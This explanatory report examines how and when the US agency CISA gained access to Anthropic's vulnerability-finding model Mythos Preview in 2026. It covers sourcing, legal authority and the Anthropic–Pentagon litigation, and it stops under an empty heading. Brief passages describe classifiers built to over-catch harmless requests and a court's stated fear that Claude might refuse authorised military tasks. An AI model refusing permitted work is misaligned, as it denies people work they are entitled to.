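# CISA's access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview

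## What are CISA and Mythos Preview?

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, defends the computer networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Claude Mythos Preview is an artificial intelligence model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave it only to organisations it chose, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CISA obtained full access in June 2026, according to a US official and a second unnamed person in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The official added that the White House had not yet set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model.

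### Vulnerabilities and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to gain access to a system, steal data or cause a failure. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Every organisation that runs the software must install the patch, and any machine without it stays open to attack.

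A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about. No patch exists for it, so a defender who finds one has to report it to the developer and limit the damage in other ways until it is fixed. A known flaw usually has a patch already, and the defender's work is to find the machines that still lack it. Much of CISA's routine work on federal networks concerns known flaws, whereas Mythos Preview attracted attention mainly for finding zero-days.

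### CISA's mandate and powers

Congress gave CISA its present name and form in November 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* section, CISA's director carries out the Secretary of Homeland Security's duties towards federal information systems. *Title 44* of the Code assigns the underlying powers to the Secretary.

The best known is the binding operational directive, an order that civilian federal agencies must follow. CISA's *Cybersecurity Governance* lists several, including directives on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, requiring agencies to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and on fixing flaws in systems reachable from the internet. CISA also scans those systems itself. ExecutiveGov reported that a June 2026 directive gives agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

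The Secretary can issue an emergency directive in response to a substantial threat that is known or reasonably suspected. The directive must use the least intrusive means possible and last no longer than necessary. Past directives addressed flaws in Microsoft Exchange and VMware products.

Since 2021 Title 44 has also allowed the department to hunt for threats and vulnerabilities inside federal systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". This power covers only searching, and CISA does not run other agencies' computers. It can operate security tools for an agency, or the agency's whole security programme, only when asked by that agency.

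CISA oversees more than 100 civilian agencies, which it says have independent networks and differing tolerance for risk. A neighbouring section of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires each agency to build and run its own security programme. The agency's chief information officer (CIO), who is responsible for its computer systems, reports to the agency's head every year on how well the programme works.

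On a plain reading, these provisions would let CISA use a vulnerability-finding model in its own hunting without asking permission. To run the model as a service for another agency, CISA would need that agency to request it. Fixing the vulnerabilities it found would mostly fall to the agency's staff or the company that wrote the software, though CISA could order the agency to act.

CISA has less authority over private companies, and its directives do not bind them. It coordinates the national effort to protect critical infrastructure, and it gives owners and operators analysis, expertise and technical help when they ask for it.

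### Other offices in federal cybersecurity

Four other bodies come up repeatedly in accounts of the government's dealings with Mythos Preview.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that prepares the president's budget and houses the federal chief information officer. Under Title 44, OMB's director oversees agencies' information security policies, sets the standards agencies must meet and enforces compliance. CISA puts those policies into practice through directives, and the OMB director may revise or repeal any directive that departs from them.

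Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in 2021 inside the Executive Office of the President, and Sean Cairncross heads it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6*, the director is the president's principal adviser on coordinating cybersecurity policy, including the adoption of emerging technology that could strengthen or weaken the country's defences. The office reviews agencies' budget proposals and recommends changes to their policies and staffing. It cannot take over their work, because the statute does not alter any department head's operational authority. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* argues that the director has no independent legal authority and differs little from any other presidential adviser.

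ONCD's own statute gives it no power to order CISA to use or not use a tool. But the Secretary of Homeland Security exercises the Title 44 powers subject to the president's direction, so CISA would find it hard to ignore an ONCD instruction that the president backed.

CISA's authority does not cover "national security systems", which include systems used for intelligence, code-breaking, military command and weapons, and systems that hold classified information. Routine payroll and personnel systems are not in this category. CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* states the same exclusion and extends it to certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, is the national manager for national security systems. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, and Defense One noted that cyber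 operators in the intelligence community and the Defense Department could use models like Mythos to speed up offensive hacking. CISA's job is defence only, so reports that the NSA or the military has a model are little evidence of whether civilian agencies do.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes the center as industry's primary contact in the government for testing and research on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In May 2026, CAISI announced plans to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cybersecurity risks before their release, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CAISI's role is to study what models can do, not to defend networks with them.

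### The April announcement

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose strength in cybersecurity comes from its skill with code: a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its flaws. In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said it had used Mythos Preview over a few weeks to identify thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

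These figures were Anthropic's own, and outsiders could check only some of the findings at the time. Anthropic described a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint it could later use to prove what it had known, and promised details once they were fixed.

Anthropic withheld the model because the same skill serves attackers and defenders. It did not want to offer models of this class widely until it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less capable model in its Opus line. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that other companies would release comparable models in six to 18 months. Anthropic restricted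 the release to give defenders that time to repair important software.

Graham said Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, a detail that later retellings tend to omit. The company had been testing the model internally and with a very small outside group, and decided on the restricted launch after hearing their feedback.

### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Members used the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic announced the programme with eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits to cover members' initial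 use of the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners were to share what they learned where possible, and Anthropic committed to reporting publicly within 90 days.

Accounts of the programme's initial size differ slightly. Anthropic counted "over 40 additional organizations" on top of the launch partners, while Axios included the eleven launch partners in a total of more than 40. Anthropic later gave a figure of roughly 50 initial partners, which fits its own earlier wording better than Axios's count.

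That later figure comes from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, in which the company announced about 150 new partner organisations from more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200. The new partners included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many of them maintain software that others, including governments, depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before gaining access. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

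By then the first members had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to checking, reporting and patching them. Many partners had also begun using the model to write patches.

No federal agency is among the eleven named launch partners. Anthropic said in April that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials, and a company official told Axios that it had been briefing CISA and the Commerce Department on the risks and benefits. Being briefed on the model is different from having access to it, though the two are easy to confuse in accounts of that month. It is also unclear from the membership lists who had the model later, because Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June.

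### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, the same month as the reports about CISA, Anthropic launched two more models with similar names. It calls all three "Mythos-class", a label for their level of capability.

| Model | Announced | Who could use it at launch | Price per million tokens (word fragments), input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Project Glasswing members | $25 / $125, once credits ran out |
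| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Project Glasswing members, as an upgrade | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The general public | $10 / $50 |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests that involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that look like attempts to copy the model's abilities. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers those requests instead. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious enough to sometimes catch harmless requests. A security team using Fable 5 would therefore lose much of the ability that drew it to the Mythos models. Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

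Mythos Preview is an earlier model than Mythos 5. Anthropic expected users to find Mythos 5 comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price, and offered the upgrade to everyone who already had Mythos Preview.

The model names are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) is about Fable 5, but a reader who saw only the headline could wrongly conclude that Mythos Preview had gone on public sale. The difference became legally important within days, when the US imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The June report on CISA's access concerned Mythos Preview, which Defense One distinguished from its successor.

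Anthropic has since introduced successors to both the model and the programme. On 6 October 2026 it announced an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and said that existing Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access level. The models it listed for the new programme included Mythos 5.1 but not Mythos Preview. By November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and the model described in its *Claude Fable 5.2* to the public.

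## What was reported in June 2026, and how well is it sourced?

The report that CISA had obtained Mythos Preview began with a single article by David DiMolfetta, who covers cybersecurity for Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication on government technology. Defense One, a sister publication, carried the article on 17 June 2026. DiMolfetta relied on a US official and a second person he described only as familiar with the matter. Both asked for anonymity because they were discussing internal deliberations.

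### The 17 June report

Both sources told DiMolfetta that CISA now had full access to Mythos Preview. Only the US official said that CISA had received access around a week earlier and that ONCD had not yet set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model. CISA did not respond to a request for comment, and DiMolfetta reported no comment from Anthropic or the White House.

Defense One's subheading presents the date and the lack of guidance as fact, so a reader who went no further would wrongly think that these claims were as well supported as the claim of access.

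DiMolfetta did not quote either source directly, so the phrases "full access" and "clear parameters" are his own summary, and the sources may have put things differently. He did not cite an email, a contract or any other document.

An earlier article gives the official's claim about ONCD some support. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 10 June 2026) reported that agency technology leaders complained of having no clear direction on obtaining or using the model. The complaints concerned federal agencies in general, and DiMolfetta worked on both articles, so the two are not fully independent.

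### When did CISA get access?

A week before 17 June is about 10 June, which is hard to reconcile with an article from the same newsroom. Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, reported shortly after noon in Washington on 11 June that a White House official had said CISA did not yet use Mythos and that access was "imminent".

Kelley had three sources, including the White House official. According to the full article, which Washington Technology also carried, they described a proposal for CISA to coordinate Mythos scans across the government. CISA would use the model to look for vulnerabilities in other agencies' networks, particularly in internet-facing systems. Officials had been discussing the idea for a few weeks.

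There are several ways to reconcile the two accounts:

- **The official was speaking loosely.** "Around a week" could mean five or six days, which would put access on 11 or 12 June. CISA might have received the model within hours of Kelley's article. DiMolfetta seems to have understood the sequence this way, since he mentioned the earlier report of imminent access without remarking on any conflict.
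- **The White House official spoke some days before publication.** Kelley did not date the conversation. Her article includes remarks that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, made on 10 June, so she finished it that day or later, but she could have interviewed the official earlier.
- **CISA had access but had not started using it.** Its staff could have had working accounts on 10 June without having run the model on anything. This explains the statement that CISA did not yet use Mythos, but not the statement that access was still to come. For that, the White House official would have to have meant something broader than the first accounts, such as the "full" access that DiMolfetta later reported.
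- **One official was wrong or out of date.** Anthropic controls who can use the model, and news that it had admitted CISA might have taken a day or two to reach everyone in the White House.

Kelley's wording is also slightly ambiguous. Her phrase "agency access" probably means access for CISA, but it could mean access for federal agencies in general. She quotes only the word "imminent" from the official and paraphrases the rest of the statement.

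The public record does not show which explanation is right. The dates differ by only a few days, and under any of these explanations CISA received the model about nine weeks after Anthropic announced it.

### What "full access" leaves undefined

"Full" suggests a contrast with more limited access, such as a trial, a restricted version of the model or the use of another organisation's account. DiMolfetta did not explain which contrast he or his sources meant. The term has no standard meaning in federal procurement or in Anthropic's public descriptions of Project Glasswing.

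The phrase "full access" does not specify how many people could use Mythos Preview. In ordinary usage, it could describe a handful of specialists with accounts or a whole division with the model built into its daily tools.

The systems on which CISA could run the model are also unknown. They might have included only the agency's own software, or also other agencies' source code and live networks. The proposal Kelley described would have required the broadest of these permissions. In DiMolfetta's reporting, neither source said the White House had approved the proposal, and the official's remark about missing parameters suggests that the White House had not settled the question.

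DiMolfetta also did not describe any safeguards. Anthropic might have blocked some kinds of request or monitored how CISA used the model. CISA might have restricted who could see the results, which matters because a list of unpatched flaws in government systems would be useful to an attacker.

DiMolfetta also did not report the contractual basis for CISA's access. He wrote that Anthropic had made its Mythos models available only through Project Glasswing, which implies that CISA joined the programme, but he did not say so directly. The programme expanded on 2 June, which would fit the timing, but CISA could equally have made a separate arrangement.

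The cost of CISA's access is unknown because the June reports do not cover whether the agency paid Anthropic's published price, received free credits or had other terms.

### Briefing, testing and deployment

Officials can be briefed on a model, test it or deploy it. In a test, they run the model themselves to measure its abilities or see whether it suits their work. When they deploy it, they use it on real systems and act on what it finds.

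Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, citing two unnamed sources. It also reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department, that CAISI was testing the model, and that the NSA was using it.

With access, CISA could test or deploy Mythos Preview, but access is not evidence that it did either. In the 17 June report, DiMolfetta did not say that CISA had scanned a network, examined any code or found a vulnerability.

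### How reliable are the two sources?

DiMolfetta's readers cannot tell where either source worked. The "U.S. official" might be someone at CISA or the White House, or an employee of another agency who had heard about the decision. The second person might work for the government, Anthropic or a contractor, and may not have known about the access firsthand. If both sources heard about it from the same colleague, the second would add little.

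We also can't add up the sources from the different articles, because they may overlap. Kelley's three sources and DiMolfetta's two could be anywhere from three to five people. The White House official of 11 June could even be the US official of 17 June, though the apparent conflict over dates makes that somewhat less likely.

Still, the claim of access is fairly credible. It concerns a named model and a named agency, it came from a reporter who regularly covers that agency, and it followed a report that access was close. A knowledgeable official is also unlikely to be confused about something so simple. The date is less certain because it rests on one person's approximate recollection. The claim about ONCD calls for even more caution. It also has a single source, and "clear" is a matter of judgement. An official at ONCD might have thought the existing instructions were good enough.

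We can infer very little from CISA's failure to respond when journalists reported in June that it had access to the model. Its spokespeople also declined to comment in April, when Axios reported that the agency did not have the model, so its silence in June is not a tacit confirmation.

The best corroboration that CISA had access came from another news organisation. Reuters' *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, published on 6 July, cited three people familiar with the matter. Reuters had been asking CISA about the subject in June, so its journalists were not just following up the July announcements.

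That report is limited evidence for the June one. Its sources were also anonymous, and they might include one or both of the people who spoke to DiMolfetta. Reuters also referred to "Mythos" without specifying whether it meant Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The report supports the claim that CISA had a Mythos model by early July, but it does not confirm the date in June or the word "full".

### Retellings of the story

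The story spread to many websites, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. Nextgov/FCW, Defense One and Washington Technology are all published by GovExec and share articles, so the same text on two of these sites is one piece of reporting.

Other sites rewrote Defense One's report. Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool* credited Defense One and linked to its report. It added commentary on the risks of handing out powerful models before writing rules for them, but no new source or fact about CISA. It acknowledged that CISA's plans for the model were unclear and might range from a limited evaluation to support for vulnerability scanning.

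AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certifications, published a much less reliable example, *CISA AI Access*. The article attributed CISA's wait to legal reviews, security clearances and liability negotiations without citing any source. It also said Glasswing had twenty early participants, less than half of Anthropic's own count. A disclaimer on the page says some of its content may be AI-generated. The article said final confirmation of CISA's access was still pending, but this is no better as evidence against the June report than the rewrites are as evidence for it.

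The July story spread the same way. The Next Web (2026) summarised it the next day under nearly the same headline, attributed it to Reuters, and noted that almost nothing about CISA's work with the model was on the record.

### Has anyone confirmed it on the record?

As far as public reporting shows, neither Anthropic nor any named official at CISA, the Department of Homeland Security or ONCD had confirmed or denied the June report by early December 2026. A CISA representative told Reuters in June that he would check whether there was anything to share, but did not answer further emails. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' questions, and the White House did not immediately respond. CPO Magazine reported in July that Anthropic had not commented publicly on federal use of its products while the government's ban on the company was in force.

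The closest thing to official confirmation is a July announcement by the White House (2026) about a different project, Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. The announcement lists CISA among the agencies involved and includes statements by Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. It refers several times to "frontier AI" but does not name Mythos or any other model.

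According to CyberScoop, a senior White House official told journalists on a background call that Gold Eagle would use models including Mythos to discover vulnerabilities. Journalists may report what an official says on such a call but not who said it, so this was another anonymous statement. It was also about plans for Gold Eagle, in which several departments take part, and doesn't show which of them had access to the model.

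Andersen has discussed AI in public at least twice since access became imminent. On 10 June, the date implied by the US official's estimate, he told reporters at an event held by the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, that AI would help organisations but would not solve all their problems. Washington Technology's article included those remarks and the White House official's statement about access, but nothing from Andersen on whether CISA had the model.

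Andersen spoke to reporters again on 9 September, at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reported his view that AI had transformed the threat and that many infrastructure operators feared being overwhelmed by vulnerabilities, but it does not mention Mythos. News reports include only part of what a speaker says, so he may have answered a question about the model on either occasion without any journalist reporting it.

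The Agriculture Department has been more open than CISA, which has not publicly acknowledged trying out a Mythos model. MeriTalk's *DOT, USDA See Opportunity in New AI Cyber Reality* reported that Tony Brannum, the department's chief information security officer, said at a public event on 25 August that it was "starting to pilot some of the Mythos now". He did not specify which Mythos model he meant.

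## Why did CISA wait two months?

As far as public reporting shows, nobody at CISA, the White House or Anthropic has explained why the agency went without Mythos Preview for about nine weeks. Journalists described several possible reasons for the delay. CISA had lost staff and influence, Anthropic was fighting the administration in court, and the White House was still deciding whether civilian agencies should have the model. White House control over access fits the known facts best, although no source has said officials there turned CISA down.

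### Who had the model in April?

When Axios reported on 21 April that CISA lacked access to Mythos Preview, the NSA was already using the model and CAISI was testing it. CISA still had no access a week later, according to CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic's Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026).

CAISI had started testing the model before Anthropic publicly acknowledged it, according to a Politico report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Is Reportedly Ready to Drop Its Anthropic Beef*. The Treasury was negotiating for access.

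NASA may also have had the model. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that NASA had begun deploying Mythos around mid-April. This evidence is weaker than the rest, since Lin was relaying press coverage, and a senior official said later that month that no agency had deployed the model.

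| Agency | Part of | Reported position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Defense Department | Using the model |
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Testing the model |
| NASA | Independent agency | Starting to deploy it, according to press reports |
| Treasury | Cabinet department | Negotiating for access |
| CISA | Department of Homeland Security | Briefed, but without access |

A good explanation for CISA's wait has to account for both this uneven pattern and the timing of the agency's access in June.

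### CISA's staffing, budget and leadership

CISA was much smaller in April 2026 than at the start of 2025. Axios wrote in April that it had lost more than a third of its workforce. A later Axios article, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, put the loss at roughly a third and attributed it to buyouts and budget cuts. Andersen, the acting director, told lawmakers in mid-April that the agency's resources were "more limited than I would like".

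President Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million more and as many as 766 full-time jobs, about a quarter of the staff. A proposal for a future year could not have reduced CISA's capacity in April, but it may have done harm in other ways. An industry source told Axios that the cuts and the uncertainty about CISA's future had left companies unsure whom to share threat intelligence with. By then, Andersen had also told employees that the agency would hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles.

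The agency had no permanent director. Sean Plankey had withdrawn from consideration earlier in the year, and Trump had not nominated anyone else. CISA had also not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. That vacancy may have mattered more than the overall loss of staff, because a chief AI officer would have been an obvious person to press for early access to a new model.

CISA had lost influence as well as people. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates the agency with Chris Krebs, its former director, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Andersen joined ONCD's early calls with technology companies about Mythos and similar models, but one source said he had little influence on the process. An industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White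 House, said the agency would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but now lacked the senior staff to do so.

Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, said that starving CISA of "personnel, resources and leadership" put national security at risk. He was criticising the agency's general condition and did not say it had caused the wait for Mythos Preview. Some experts questioned how well CISA had protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts.

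This turmoil may help explain why CISA was not among the first to get access. Someone had to argue that the agency needed the model, and it had few people with enough standing to do so. But Axios said it was unclear whether the turmoil had played any role, and no later report has established a link.

CISA's weakness also does not explain why the Treasury was still waiting. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was close to the president and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in person that month. If a department with that much influence could not get the model quickly, a stronger CISA might not have either.

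The agency also hadn't recovered by the time it got access. Andersen was still only acting director in June, and CISA could hardly have rebuilt its workforce in the seven weeks after Axios's report. In any case, a staff shortage would be a bigger obstacle to using the model well than to receiving it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the administration

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the undisputed facts in Lin's August judgment, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping two. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a human decision.

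Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It also argued that Congress had written existing surveillance law without anticipating what AI could do. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to "immediately cease" using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story, noted that no US company had publicly received this designation before. Congress had written the laws behind it to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration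 by adversaries.

Anthropic's two restrictions had little to do with CISA's work, which involves no weapons or mass surveillance. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported on 16 April that most of the Pentagon's concerns did not apply to non-military work. An administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's tools.

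The president's order still reached CISA. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up "firewall blocks to restrict all-DHS users from accessing Anthropic's tools", according to documents Lin cited, and this presumably covered CISA's employees. The instruction is the most direct evidence that the dispute affected CISA, but the blocks date from about a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

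#### The March and April rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had issued his designation under two different laws. One went to the federal district court in San Francisco and the other to the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit.

On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) temporarily barred the defendant agencies from enforcing the president's order or keeping in place any instruction that carried it out. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the Department of Homeland Security among the defendants. Lin delayed the injunction for seven days, so it took effect at the start of April, just before the announcement of Mythos Preview. If Homeland Security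 complied promptly, something other than its firewall blocks kept CISA from the model.

Her order did not require any agency to work with Anthropic. The Pentagon could move to other suppliers, and the other defendants could do anything that had been lawful before 27 February. CISA could therefore choose whether to seek Mythos Preview.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 8 April, the day after the announcement. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They compared the likely harm on each side and concluded that one company's financial losses mattered less than judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful.

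That ruling left the Pentagon's bar in place but did not extend it to civilian agencies. The judges noted that the Pentagon had not stopped its contractors from using Claude in work for other customers. So by mid-April, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government.

Officials may still have been nervous. The president had told them to stop using the company's products, and the injunction protecting officials who kept using them was temporary and under appeal. Reuters also reported that the law at issue in Washington could lead to a ban across the civilian government after a review by several agencies. A cautious CIO had good reason to wait for a clear signal from the White House before adopting an Anthropic model, although no source has said that anyone at CISA reasoned this way.

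#### What the dispute leaves unexplained

The most obvious difficulty is that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using the model even though that department was the only one that had formally declared Anthropic a risk.

Several civilian bodies had also obeyed the president in March and then changed course. Bessent announced on 2 March that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products, but by April the department was negotiating for Mythos. Offices in the Commerce Department removed the products in early March, but the department's CAISI tested Mythos. According to Lin, NASA ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services before reports emerged that it had begun deploying Mythos. The dispute did not stop agencies that had permission and a strong reason to work with Anthropic.

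The litigation does not explain the timing either, because the legal position in early June was almost the same as in April. The D.C. Circuit had heard arguments on 19 May but had not ruled, and Lin's injunction was still in force. Although Anthropic asked Lin for a final judgment on 10 June, close to the day CISA reportedly got access, no court decision ended the agency's wait.

#### Where the litigation stands

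The two courts have since reached opposite results. On 27 August, Lin issued a final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had denied it a chance to respond before penalising it. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and not authorised by the law Hegseth had cited. She cancelled the designation and barred the government from carrying out the president's order.

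Mythos was part of Lin's reasoning. She wrote that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would seek to collaborate on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The government's appeal against her March injunction was still pending in October.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the separate designation, two to one. As ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised and necessary. He considered a company's good intentions irrelevant under this law. The majority said it did not dispute the conclusions of the California case, which concerned a different statute.

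The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and prevent contractors from using it in defence work. The decision does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The court had not yet announced a decision.

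### White House control of access

#### OMB's email

Agencies began asking OMB in April whether they could use Mythos. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, replied on 14 April in an email with the subject line "Mythos Model Access". He sent it to technology and cybersecurity chiefs at Cabinet departments, including officials at the Department of Homeland Security.

Bloomberg obtained the email, and The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's story under the headline *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI*. Barbaccia wrote that OMB was working with AI companies and the intelligence community on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He told recipients to expect more information in the coming weeks but did not promise access or a date.

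Bloomberg presented this as preparation to give agencies the model. OMB disputed that three days later in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026). A spokesperson said there was no policy change and no OMB policy process under way, adding, "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies."

Both statements could be true, because officials may have been discussing safeguards without starting a formal process or approving anything. But a technology chief who received the email on Tuesday and read the spokesperson's comments on Friday would have had little idea what to expect.

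Barbaccia described the government as the body that might release the model to agencies, although Anthropic owned it and chose who could use it. The agencies that wrote to OMB also seem to have assumed they needed permission.

He also referred to a "modified version", so work on new safeguards might explain some of the delay. But Defense One mentioned no modification in June, so officials may have abandoned the idea.

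#### Barbaccia's remarks on 28 April

Barbaccia told CyberScoop on 28 April that no federal agency had deployed Mythos and that ONCD was coordinating the government's approach. His experience with the model was limited to evaluations and benchmark tests.

This is hard to reconcile with the reports about the NSA. He may have been thinking only of the civilian agencies whose technology policy he helps to coordinate, or he may not have counted trials as deployment. Neither reading fully explains the reports that NASA, a civilian agency, had begun deploying the model.

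Barbaccia also gave a technical reason for caution. He said "the jury is still out" on how the model would perform against networks with alarms and human defenders, because the evaluations he had seen took place in laboratories. He also said that some flaws are exploitable in theory but matter little in practice, so agencies should focus on protecting their most valuable systems. These doubts could justify a slow rollout across the government, but they are a weaker reason to keep the model from CISA, whose specialists could have helped find out how well it worked on real networks.

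#### The draft guidance

On 29 April, Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain risk designation and adopt new models, including Mythos. One source described the effort as a way to "save face and bring em back in". Officials were meeting with companies that week to discuss possible wording, some of which could have reversed an OMB directive against using Anthropic's products.

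Lin's injunction had already barred the defendant agencies from maintaining instructions that carried out the president's order. Axios did not say whether civilian agencies still treated OMB's directive as binding. If they did, that would explain much of the delay.

The White House said reports about what any announcement would contain were speculation. A few days later, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reported that the talks were still in flux and that no draft was final. Trump did not sign Executive Order 14409, on AI security, until June.

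#### The objection to adding 70 companies

On the day Axios described the draft guidance, an administration official confirmed to Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Edge Singapore, that members of the administration had told Anthropic they disagreed with its plan to expand access to Mythos. The plan would have added about 70 companies and organisations, raising the total from roughly 50 to 120. The Wall Street Journal had reported the White House's objection first.

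Officials had two concerns, one of which was misuse, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. A small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, which made any expansion look riskier.

Officials also worried about computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarised the Journal's report that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. They feared that more users would limit the government's own access to the model.

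Anthropic rejected the second concern. A spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was having "collaborative conversations" with the government about admitting more organisations.

The episode shows that the White House expected a say in whom Anthropic admitted, and that the company was willing to discuss the matter. It does not show that the White House opposed access for CISA, because the objection concerned outside organisations. To protect the government's share of capacity, the White House might even have favoured a federal agency over a private applicant, though it could also have favoured the NSA, which already used the model, over any newcomer.

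Anthropic announced about 150 new partners on 2 June, more than twice the number the White House had opposed in April. Public reports do not show whether officials had changed their minds or Anthropic went ahead without their agreement. CISA reportedly got access about a week later.

#### How well this explanation fits

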